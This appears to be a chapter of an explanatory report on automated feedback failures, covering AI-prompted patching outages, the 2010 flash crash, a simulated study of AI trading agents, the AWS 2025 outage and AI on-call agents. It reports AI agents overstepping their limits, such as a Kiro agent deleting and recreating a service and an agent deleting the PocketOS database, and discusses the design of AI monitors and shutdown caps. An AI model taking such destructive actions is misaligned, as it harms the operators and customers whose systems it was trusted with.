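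*Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (Crosscheck, 2026) rated this story misleading the day after the NSA's outage, because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had publicly given explanations that contradicted it. That objection is fair for the FAA but weaker for JPMorgan, since a software bug that a bank truthfully blames could have arrived with a patch. That possibility still needs evidence, and some came six days later, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed the recent banking glitches on real-time security patching prompted by AI, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). Moynihan should know what happened at his own bank, but he is less well placed to explain a rival's failure, and urgent security work is a more flattering cause for a bank to give than ordinary carelessness.

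The largest of the outages, at Microsoft, left 450 million users without email for nearly a day, according to Deutscher (2026), *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a Windows defect that affected only the configuration the email service used. The defect did no visible harm until planned maintenance reduced the number of available servers, traffic from another Microsoft product moved onto the same machines, and North American use reached its daily peak. The servers could normally have handled all three at once, but the defect made them stop responding.

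The defect came from a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer, about three months earlier, so the fix was not rushed out in the days before the outage. Microsoft has not explained what the fix was for, and it did not answer when Grantham-Philips and colleagues asked. If the fix closed a security flaw, Microsoft's case would look a little more like the NSA's. Nadella's remarks about untested patches concerned the company's general situation, and he blamed this outage on a "latent bug" and a "perfect storm" of events.

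The FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, its longest nationwide halt in 25 years, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. The trouble began with a newly installed router at a small radar facility in Arkansas. Barmann reports that nobody could yet tell whether the cause was a faulty router, tampering, or a mistake. Replacing old equipment can go wrong for the same reasons as patching old software, but nothing connects this router to a flaw found by AI.

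The government and the companies agree that there is no evidence of a cyberattack behind any of the six outages. Some experts also doubt that the outages have much in common. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, quotes the engineer Liz Fong-Jones, who sees them as the kind of cascading failure that computer systems have had for decades, with no role for AI-written code. This argument is strong against the idea that AI wrote the faulty software, but weaker against the claim that flaws found by AI forced people to change too much software too quickly, which can also set off cascading failures.

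Walker's figures also make the month look less exceptional. Downdetector, a service that collects complaints about outages, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. Yet it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical. If outages occur independently at the typical rate, about one week in nine would have three or more. The number of outages can therefore be explained without a common cause, though their size might not be.

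### Bad implementation or a necessary cost?

Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the outages were "a failure of implementation". An AI model can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. The person who approves the patch then sees a recommendation, but not the systems that the patch will affect. Jeff Collins, the head of another technology company, similarly complained that machines now find flaws faster than people can test and deploy the fixes. On this view, organisations should have prepared testing and deployment before they sped up discovery.

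Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, agrees that there are too many updates to test them all fully and that some break things. But he thinks companies have to go through this phase, because attackers can exploit known flaws during testing. A transport department that finds a crack in a bridge has to stop traffic to repair it, and that disruption is better than a collapse.

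Waiting is risky in both cases, but the comparison fits less well in other ways. A transport department announces a closure and arranges a diversion, whereas JPMorgan Chase's customers had no warning. Engineers also judge how bad a crack is before they close the road, and many of the flaws that Mythos found in banks' software had low or moderate severity.

How long to test a patch depends on the flaw it fixes. Suppose that a week of tests would lower the chance that a patch causes an outage from 2% to 0.5%, that an outage would cost $10 million, and that a successful attack would cost $50 million. The tests would save $150,000 on average by preventing outages, so waiting a week is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack through the flaw is below about 0.043% a day, or 1 in 2,300. Attackers were already using the PHP flaws, so the daily risk to an exposed website was probably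 far higher, and it made sense to patch at once. For a minor flaw in a system that outsiders cannot reach, the risk may be far lower, and the tests should come first. Steinhauer's argument is therefore convincing for flaws like the PHP ones and Shah's for minor flaws in protected systems, so an organisation needs triage to decide which patches to hurry.

Better evidence could show which kind of patch did the damage in November:

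- The NSA and the banks could disclose which patches failed, how severe the flaws were, and whether attackers were already using them. If most of the failed patches closed minor flaws, haste was a mistake.
- Failures per thousand patches would separate volume from carelessness. A steady rate would mean that organisations worked as well as before but had more to do, and a rising rate would suggest that they had cut their checks too far.
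- Some organisations probably patched just as quickly but tried each patch on a few machines first. If they had fewer outages and no more break-ins, the others could have done the same.
- Break-ins at organisations that waited would show what delay really costs.

Steinhauer expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair the underlying weaknesses in their software. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, fewer than in October, but one month is too little to show a trend. Goldstein expects the numbers to climb. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode expects each more advanced model to find flaws that earlier ones missed, in which case companies would need permanently faster ways to test.

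## Automatic trades that set each other off: flash crashes

The banks that rushed out patches still had people deciding when to install them, but trading programs in financial markets buy and sell without human approval. Each trade can change the price that other programs respond to. A flash crash is a very fast fall in market prices followed by a quick recovery. The best-known one happened in the United States on 6 May 2010. The programs behind it followed fairly simple rules, so the feedback between them is easier to trace than it would be with AI models.

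### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* is the joint official account by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It starts at 2:32 p.m. New York time, when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and selling it protects an investor who owns shares against a fall in the market. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, recalled in his statement *Crash Cart* that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers.

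The company used an algorithm to sell at a target rate of 9% of the whole market's volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This rule makes sense on a calm day, because a busy market usually has many buyers. But volume includes repeat trades of the same contract, which can change hands many times without reaching anyone who wants to keep it. The staff report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, warns that high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price.

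Over the three days before the crash, the market traded about 5,900 E-minis a minute, according to trading data in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. At that volume, the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute and needed well over two hours to finish. Instead, it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute, five times as fast.

At first, other traders absorbed the sales. Some were long-term investors. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and immediately sold shares, spreading the fall to the stock market. Many contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and rarely hold anything for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the E-mini fell by about 3%. The high-frequency traders then began buying contracts from each other and quickly reselling them, which the staff report compares to passing a hot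 potato. Each resale added to the volume, which led the algorithm to sell more.

To see how strong this feedback could become, suppose that fast traders resell each contract five times within a minute. Each contract the algorithm sells then adds six to the volume, and the algorithm sells 9% of six, or about half a contract more, in the next minute. With eleven resales, each contract would lead the algorithm to sell more than one further contract, and its sales would keep growing even with no trading beyond these resales. There is no evidence that the resales reached this level in 2010, and some of the extra volume came from ordinary trading on a bad day.

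By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could place, change or withdraw orders, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its earlier level.

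### Did one seller cause the crash?

In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of American retail advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash, according to slides for an early version of *The Flash Crash*. Kirilenko and his colleagues tested that explanation using records of every E-mini trade from more than 15,000 accounts. Among the accounts that constantly bought and sold without building up large holdings, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 made up about a third of trading volume in the days before the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

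The researchers found no significant change in how these traders' holdings moved with prices while the market fell. This is good evidence that the fast traders did not start the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour, but their usual behaviour could still have done harm. Just before the five-second pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices fell considerably further. The same strategy may do much more damage when few buyers are left in the market than when there are many.

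Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants rejected the idea that the mutual fund company was to blame, and Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. The seller could then rely only on buyers in the E-mini market, although there may have been others elsewhere. In 2015 American authorities also accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of trying to push the price down with large sell orders that he never intended to fill. He later pleaded guilty, but some doubt that such a small trader could have had such a large effect.

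These explanations are partly compatible, since a large sale can do more damage if arbitrage fails or fake orders frighten buyers. They differ on how much of the fall would have happened without the algorithm, so no one can say exactly how much harm its speed added. But even if the algorithm contributed little to the fall, its rule was unsafe, because it sold faster as the market became more frantic and did not slow down when the price collapsed.

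### When stopping makes things worse

Many shares fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover. Shares of the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade. In a speech about the report, the SEC described a liquidity crisis in futures followed by a second one in shares.

The staff report attributes much of this second crisis to trading firms that stopped buying. Their systems paused automatically when prices moved beyond preset limits, so that people could assess the situation. Some of those people suspected the extreme prices were errors in their data. They also worried about their losses and whether exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. Some firms came back with lower or smaller offers, while others stayed out.

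Each firm had good reason to stop trading on data it distrusted. But every firm that left withdrew its buy orders, so the next sale pushed the price down further and could trip another firm's limit. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* describes a conference where investors and traders also complained that retail brokers had stopped filling small customers' orders themselves, which sent more orders to the exchanges. Many of those customers had placed stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level. With the real buyers gone, some of these sales went through at a cent, a placeholder price that nobody had expected to pay.

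The five-second pause in futures worked better than the firms' own pauses because it stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the firms' pauses removed mostly buyers while sell orders kept coming. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, including Accenture's, but CME Group notes that orders then went to other exchanges, which may have had fewer buyers. Whether a pause is safe therefore depends on which activity continues during it.

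### Cancelled trades and trading pauses

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel every trade more than 60% away from the earlier price, while CME Group cancelled no futures trades.

Cancellation helps people who sold at absurd prices, but any cut-off means that people with similar losses are treated very differently. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 would get it back, while one who sold for $17 would not. Cancellation can also cause losses for buyers. Suppose a trader buys that share for $15 and resells it for $30. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader owes somebody a share, has to buy one for $40, and loses $10 instead of making $15. Traders who expect this may stay away when buyers are most needed.

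Regulators therefore also tried to stop such prices from occurring. Within two weeks the SEC was working with exchanges on circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading, for individual shares. The new rule paused trading in a share whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, according to Mearian's *Automation boosts market volatility, analysts say*. A later version, called Limit Up-Limit Down, keeps the price of a large company's shares within 5% of its average over the last five minutes, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds.

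There is some evidence that pauses help. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) used Nasdaq data to compare changes in affected shares with changes in similar unaffected ones. It found that pauses tend to interrupt a run of rising or falling prices and help traders work out what a share is worth. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause. But pauses did not calm the market, which was one of the main hopes for them.

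Pauses also leave some risks uncovered. In *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, Madhavan (2012) found that the splitting of trading across many venues helps explain the extreme prices of 2010, and warned that reforms had not ruled out another crash with a different trigger. Similar events hit the markets for American government bonds in October 2014 and the British pound in October 2016, and rules for individual shares did not cover either market.

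### AI traders in a simulated market

AI agents now trade for ordinary investors. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with such agents by September 2026. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied what might happen if many agents reacted to the same event. They first gave three AI models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, 108 market descriptions, three times each. In every case the model had 300 shares of one company and could buy, sell or hold. Half the descriptions included an unsourced headline claiming that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

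With the headline, OpenAI's model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in all of them. When the models sold, they nearly always sold everything. Without the headline, OpenAI's model never traded in response to price changes, while DeepSeek's sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its shares were already worth less than it had paid.

The researchers also replayed real hoaxes, including a false report in 2013 that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Google's model sold in only 28% of cases, often because it recognised the hoax. When they replaced Obama's name with "the President", the model sold in 96%. A test based on famous past incidents can therefore make a model look much more careful than it is.

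They then built a simulated market for a single share worth $100, which ran for an hour in steps of one second. Investors called value traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar below that. If somebody sells 200 shares a second, the price should therefore settle near $97.50, where value traders buy 200 a second. The market also became more fragile as prices swung more. Up to 800 AI agents, each with 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes, though not all at the same moment, according to the probabilities measured in the first stage.

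Wang and Saxena ran each setup 50 times and counted a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. In a market without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. When 100 DeepSeek agents were trading, the same headline crashed the market in only 2% of runs, but the share rose to 30% for 150 agents and 92% for 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever of the three models the agents used.

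The agents could also cause a crash without any false news. When an ordinary investor sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes in a market without agents, the price fell by 2.6%. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the same sale led to a flash crash in 94% of runs, because the agents sold as the price fell and pushed it down further. Agents using OpenAI's model did not react to price changes and made no difference here.

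Faster decisions made this worse. In a larger shock modelled on the 2010 crash, the price fell by 9.2% without agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents deciding every four minutes, and 35.9% when those agents decided every minute. The agents followed the same selling rule at both speeds, so the difference is error amplification as defined earlier. The faster agents sold again before the value traders had absorbed the previous sales, much as the software worsened a server shortage by correcting it too often.

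Wang and Saxena tested several limits, with these results for 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Limit | Fall after fake headline | Fall after ordinary large sale | Fall in 2010-sized shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without limits | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents ignore news without a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
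| Each agent stops trading after losing 3% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| All agents freeze for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| The last three limits together | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze worked well against all three shocks because it followed a fixed rule and did not wait for an AI model's output. Limit Up-Limit Down helped much less. It never triggered a pause after the fake headline, because the agents' sales were spread over about four minutes and lowered the five-minute average that sets the limit. The second-source rule worked perfectly in the table only because the fake headline had no second source. When the check failed for half of the agents, 88% of runs crashed.

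What agents do when they reach their loss limit also matters. When they sold all their shares after losing 3%, instead of just ceasing to trade, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limits, as stop-loss orders had done in 2010.

The freeze sometimes triggers when there is no crash to prevent. In a calm hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Google agents an average of 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these false positives to 0.2 and 1.5, and still prevented the crashes when combined with the limit on losses.

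Even with a mixture of all three models, 200 agents crashed the market in 92% of headline runs. Varying the agents' timing helped more. When each agent kept its own schedule, deciding anywhere from once a minute to once every ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%.

These percentages describe the simulated market and are not forecasts. Real agents hold different shares, and nobody knows how many holders of the same share would see the same headline. In a simulated market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to crash the market in every run. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to trade the same company's shares on the same model's decisions.

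The simulation also leaves out much of what went wrong in 2010. It has only one share and one exchange, so orders cannot move elsewhere and arbitrage cannot fail. It also has no high-frequency traders to pass shares around. Most importantly, its value traders know the true price and never leave the market. Freezing the AI agents therefore removes mainly sellers, and the remaining buyers can restore the price. If the AI agents were the main buyers, the same freeze could resemble the firms' pauses in 2010. Wang and Saxena's results support limits that work outside the AI model, but they cannot establish that stopping every agent is always safe.

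### From traders to overseers

AI overseers can also react to one another. Suppose two monitors watch the same coding agent, and each is more likely to raise a warning after the other does. If one raises a false alarm and the other follows, the second warning seems to confirm the first. Someone who sees twenty warnings may think there is a lot of evidence, just as the selling algorithm took heavy trading as a sign of many buyers. A better design would attach the original observation to every warning, so that people and monitors can count observations instead of warnings. This would not help if both monitors misread the same observation.

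The fixed limits can be applied fairly directly to AI oversight. A company could cap how many agents its overseers may shut down in a minute without a person's approval, and enforce the cap with ordinary software that no model can overrule. The company also has to decide what happens when an overseer stops. If a permission classifier shuts itself down because its data look wrong, and the coding agent keeps working, nothing is left to block a dangerous command. Pausing the agent as well is usually safer, unless other systems depend on its work, in which case they need a fallback.

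Recovery may be much harder outside a market. When a price falls too far, other traders can make money by buying, and in 2010 a five-second pause was enough for some of them to return. Nobody profits from noticing that a monitor has wrongly blocked a harmless agent, so the block may last until a person investigates, and a pause in oversight is useful only if someone is available to do that.

However, traders are rivals who hide their plans from each other, so no one could have tested all their programs together before May 2010. A company that runs all of its own monitors can test them together by feeding them one false alarm and counting how many warnings and shutdowns follow.

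## Automatic repairs that spread a fault: cloud outages

An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, on 19–20 October 2025 lasted about fourteen and a half hours and disrupted databases, servers and other services at its data centres in Northern Virginia. AWS's programs had undone each other's work, even though AWS owned all of them and, unlike the traders of 2010, could have tested them together. The software at fault was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, not AI. Some of it performed automated remediation, meaning it repaired faults without a person approving each repair. Companies are now starting to give that job to AI agents.

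### An old plan and a clean-up job

The outage began in DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* explains that DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region. AWS updates these records automatically because they change whenever machines fail or are added.

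One program regularly wrote a new plan, a list of the machines that should receive traffic. Three identical workers in separate locations looked for new plans and copied them into the directory. AWS used three so that the updates would continue if one failed. Shortly before midnight, they got in each other's way:

1. One worker checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and began to update the records one at a time.
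2. Unusual delays held this worker up. Meanwhile the planning program wrote many newer plans, and another worker quickly applied one of them to every record.
3. The delayed worker reached DynamoDB's main record and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check, which by then was out of date.
4. The faster worker had finished and started a clean-up job, which deleted plans many generations old. One of them was the plan that the delayed worker had just put into use.

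DynamoDB's main record lost all its addresses at 11:48 p.m. The deletion also stopped every worker from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage. Engineers traced the problem to DNS after 50 minutes and restored the records by hand at 2:25 a.m.

AWS calls the flaw a race condition, an error that appears only when several operations finish in an unlucky order. The delayed worker's check was correct when it ran, but the worker relied on it long afterwards. A safer design makes the check part of the action. In a "conditional write", the database accepts a change only if the record is still in the expected state, so it would have refused the old plan. The clean-up job needed a similar check that nothing was using the plan it was about to delete. A rule against publishing an empty list would have been a further safeguard. Google's software lacked a comparable check,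 which let it treat "none" as "all".

The fault required a slow worker, but the speed of the planning program probably mattered too, because the clean-up job measured a plan's age by how many newer plans existed. AWS has not given the real intervals between plans, but suppose the job deletes plans more than ten generations old and a worker is 15 minutes late. If a new plan appears every minute, the late plan is 15 generations old and the job deletes it, but if one appears every ten minutes, the late plan is only one or two generations old and survives. In the second case, DynamoDB would have had a somewhat outdated list of addresses, most of which would probably still have worked. However, slower planning would also have left broken machines in the directory for longer.

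### Renewals that expired in the queue

Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m., but they still could not start new virtual servers. AWS tracks the physical machines that host these servers through leases, temporary registrations that its software confirms every few minutes. The confirmations depended on DynamoDB, so leases across the region had been running out for more than two and a half hours. Existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS does not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

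When DynamoDB returned, the lease software tried to register all these machines again. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The software kept running but made no progress, a state AWS describes as "congestive collapse".

As a hypothetical example, suppose 120,000 machines request a lease at once, the software handles 5,000 requests a minute in order of arrival, and a request expires after ten minutes. In the first ten minutes, 50,000 machines get a lease. The other 70,000 requests expire, and those machines send new ones, which join the back of the queue. The software spends the next 14 minutes on the expired requests, and by the time it reaches the new ones, they have expired too. The third round of requests waits 18 minutes and the fourth 22, so no more machines ever get a lease. If the software discarded expired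 requests instead of processing them, every machine would have a lease within 24 minutes.

AWS had no procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the lease servers, which emptied the queues. Every machine had a lease by 5:28.

The recovery then overloaded the next system, which sends each new virtual server its network settings. That system had a night's worth of changes to process, and from 6:21 it fell behind. Customers could start servers again, but some of the new servers had no working connection.

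### Healthy machines taken out of service

AWS's load balancers spread traffic across many machines. A separate health check tests these machines regularly and removes any that fail. That morning it also tested new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived. These servers failed the test, passed once their settings arrived, and sometimes failed again, so the health check kept removing working machines and putting them back. As with the server shortage in the earlier example, the readings lagged behind the system's actions.

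The constant changes overloaded the health check itself. Its tests ran late, and the delays triggered a stronger response that took all of a load balancer's capacity in one location out of service. This left some applications with too little capacity for their traffic. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. When engineers switched off the automatic removals at 9:36, all the healthy machines returned to service and the connection errors stopped. AWS ran without this safeguard for the next four and a half hours.

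Suppose an application runs in three locations, each at 60% of its capacity. If the software removes one location, the other two run at 90%, and users notice nothing. If it removes a second, the last one would have to carry 180% of its capacity. A rule that lets software remove only one location at a time would prevent this even if the health check were completely wrong.

AWS is adding a rate limit of this kind, a cap on how much an automated system may do in a given time. It will restrict how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger the stronger response. When the health check is right, the cap can leave broken machines in service. If 40 of 100 machines are broken and the software may remove only 20, a quarter of the remaining 80 are broken and still receive traffic. But when many machines fail the check at the same moment, a fault in the check or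 in something the machines share is more likely than dozens of separate breakdowns, so a sudden mass failure is a good reason to bring in a person.

Amazon's data warehouse service, Redshift, had an even longer outage because its software tried to replace machines when no replacements were available. When some machines' credentials expired, the software automatically began replacing those machines. AWS could not start new servers, so the databases got stuck partway through the replacement and could not answer queries. Engineers restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended. The software could have avoided this by securing a new machine before giving up the old one.

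AWS's other fixes address the same failures. It switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. It is building tests of the lease software's recovery, and it will limit new work entering the network system based on the length of the queue.

### Failures that outlast their cause

The lease software was still stuck almost two hours after DynamoDB had recovered. Researchers call this a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which a trigger temporarily overloads a system and the overload creates extra work, which keeps the system overloaded and doing almost nothing useful after the trigger has gone.

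In a retry storm, the extra work comes from repeated requests. Programs that receive no answer usually send the request again, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls an excellent way to deal with brief faults. But when a server is slow because it already has too many requests, retries add to the overload.

In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients gave up on a request after 5 seconds and tried again up to five times. The researchers raised demand to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. The server recovered within the next half-hour when its queue could hold only 35 requests, but not when it could hold 150.

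The server can handle 10 requests a second, so a request at the back of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, and the client gives up long before the server answers. With retries, each request can then turn into six, and 5 requests a second can become as many as 30. That is three times what the server can handle, so the queue stays full. A request at the back of a queue of 35 waits only 3.5 seconds, so clients get their answers in time and do not retry.

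Many companies knowingly run systems that could fail like this. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache of recent answers handles 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000 a second. This saves a lot of money, but if the cache fails, the database suddenly receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

After reading hundreds of public incident reports, Huang and colleagues identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers usually had to reduce the load to end them, for example by refusing some requests. Two of the AWS cases resemble October 2025 closely. The table draws on AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, about an outage in September 2015, and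 on the account that AWS (2021) published of an outage that December:

| | September 2015 | December 2021 | October 2025 (leases only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A brief network fault | Automation that added capacity and set off a surge of connections | The loss of DynamoDB |
| What kept it going | Storage servers kept asking for lists of the data they should hold | Programs kept trying to reconnect | Machines' leases expired before the software could complete them |
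| What slowed recovery | Engineers could not add capacity to the overloaded system | Engineers lost their live monitoring | There was no recovery procedure |
| What ended it | Pausing requests, then adding capacity | Diverting or switching off traffic and adding capacity | Limiting new work and restarting servers |
| Duration | About 5 hours | About 7 hours | About 3 hours |

After the 2015 outage, AWS gave its storage servers more time and reduced how often they sent requests, but in 2025 a different AWS system failed in much the same way. The programs involved in the 2021 outage had a standard protection, waiting longer between attempts, but a hidden defect stopped it from working properly. The defective code had been in use for years before an unusual surge exposed the problem.

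Investigators of such outages tend to look for the trigger. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the term, as arguing that the root cause is the feedback loop, because many triggers can start the same loop. On this view, correcting the race condition will prevent a repeat of the DNS failure but will not stop another long database outage from jamming the lease software.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, think that even the focus on overload is too narrow. They locate the fault in how components interact. After a shock, each component adjusts to stabilize itself, and its adjustments destabilize the others. At a large gaming company, for example, the number of active servers kept rising and falling. AWS's health check, which kept removing and restoring working machines, also seems to fit this description better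 than that of a simple retry storm.

Their model of a retry storm also suggests a fix that does not require turning customers away. The server may only need to handle new requests before repeated ones, since many of the repeats are for work it has already done. An automated repair system could similarly handle new problems before retrying repairs that have already failed.

### Should an AI agent respond first?

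When software breaks at night, an alert usually wakes an on-call engineer. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that AI agents should respond first and wake a person only for new problems they cannot solve. He says companies set few alerts because engineers' attention is scarce. An agent could examine thousands of small irregularities that people ignore and catch some before they became outages. Tane is building a company around this idea, so he has a commercial interest in it.

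*AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on how Google keeps its services running, supports his argument about volume. They report that organisations aim for up to four times as much output from programmers who use AI, and they do not think human review can keep up with that much code. If more changes cause more faults, the people on call will also have more to repair.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, replied to Tane with the prediction described earlier, that agents will one day make a difficult incident worse before anyone else gets involved. He agrees that controlling a complex system takes a complex controller, so agents might be good at the job, but their complexity also makes them hard to understand when they fail. Engineers can usually guess what a colleague has tried, but an agent may have done something no colleague would. Hochstein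 can even imagine people fighting agents that keep repeating a failed repair. That would be a retry storm in which each retry also changes the system.

The two disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell when it can't solve a problem. Tane's plan depends on the agent asking for help at the right time, and an agent that confidently accepts a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Anthropic's model Claude running, describes a New Year's Eve when Claude investigated a burst of errors. Claude found about 200 accounts that were each sending exactly 22 images, traced them to a batch of some 4,000 accounts created in the same period, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have recorded an ordinary bug and moved on.

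Claude did much worse with lost caches. When the cache that stores Claude's intermediate calculations fails, the servers have to repeat much of their work, and requests and errors rise sharply. Each time, Claude concluded that more people were using the service and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He says written instructions help with that fault, but Claude still mistakes correlation for cause with others. The mistake is especially worrying because losing a cache can start a metastable failure. An agent with permission to act might add servers, see errors fall a little, and treat the problem as solved.

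Companies that use agents on call mostly do not let them make repairs themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude investigates failures in the system that tests and releases the company's code. Half of its first analyses arrive within 14 minutes of the start of an incident. It usually proposes a fix as a code change, which an engineer reviews. A separate agent may adjust new features by itself, but only by turning them up or down with switches, which is easy to reverse.

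*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. About 97% of the agent's operations only read data, and a person has to review any fix it drafts. One night it produced a diagnosis 13 and a half minutes after an alarm, and the engineer only had to choose what to do next. The team also uses a conditional write, the safeguard that AWS's DNS workers lacked, so if ten agents notice the same incident, the shared record accepts only one request for help.

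An agent this fast might have shortened the October outage, since AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to identify DNS as the source. But they needed almost two more hours to restore the records, and later they faced a collapse that nobody had written instructions for. AWS also had to repair some of its own internal tools before it could continue the recovery. An agent that relied on those tools, or ran on the failed service, might not have worked. The same problem could arise for Palcuie, whose job includes repairing Claude when Claude is down.

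That is one reason he worries about engineers losing practice. People learn to handle serious incidents by handling easy ones. If agents take all the easy ones, the engineer called to a serious incident may never have repaired anything under pressure.

### Did an AI agent's repair take down an AWS service?

The best-known report of an AI agent causing an outage with its own fix concerns Kiro and a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of those people calling this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that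 nobody else had to approve their changes.

Amazon responded that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It also called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

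Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same system, but this does not show that a person would have. An engineer fixing a small problem may well hesitate before deleting a working service, and Amazon gives no figures for comparing engineers with AI agents. Both explanations can be true, since the agent chose to delete the system and bad permissions allowed it to. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which would guard against both human and AI mistakes.

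The PocketOS case is clearer, because neither the company nor its host disputes that the agent sent the command that deleted the database. Both incidents were much smaller than the October 2025 outage, which involved no AI. So far, the evidence that agents can cause outages when they have excessive permissions is stronger than the evidence that they cause the long, complicated outages Hochstein predicts.

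### Repairs that nobody reports

Incident reports give a distorted picture of automation, because companies publish them only when something goes wrong. Isaacs and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, say that retries, health checks and similar mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. Nobody publishes a report when a health check removes a broken machine. Huang and colleagues' figures therefore show how severe failures unfold, but not how often automatic repairs fail.

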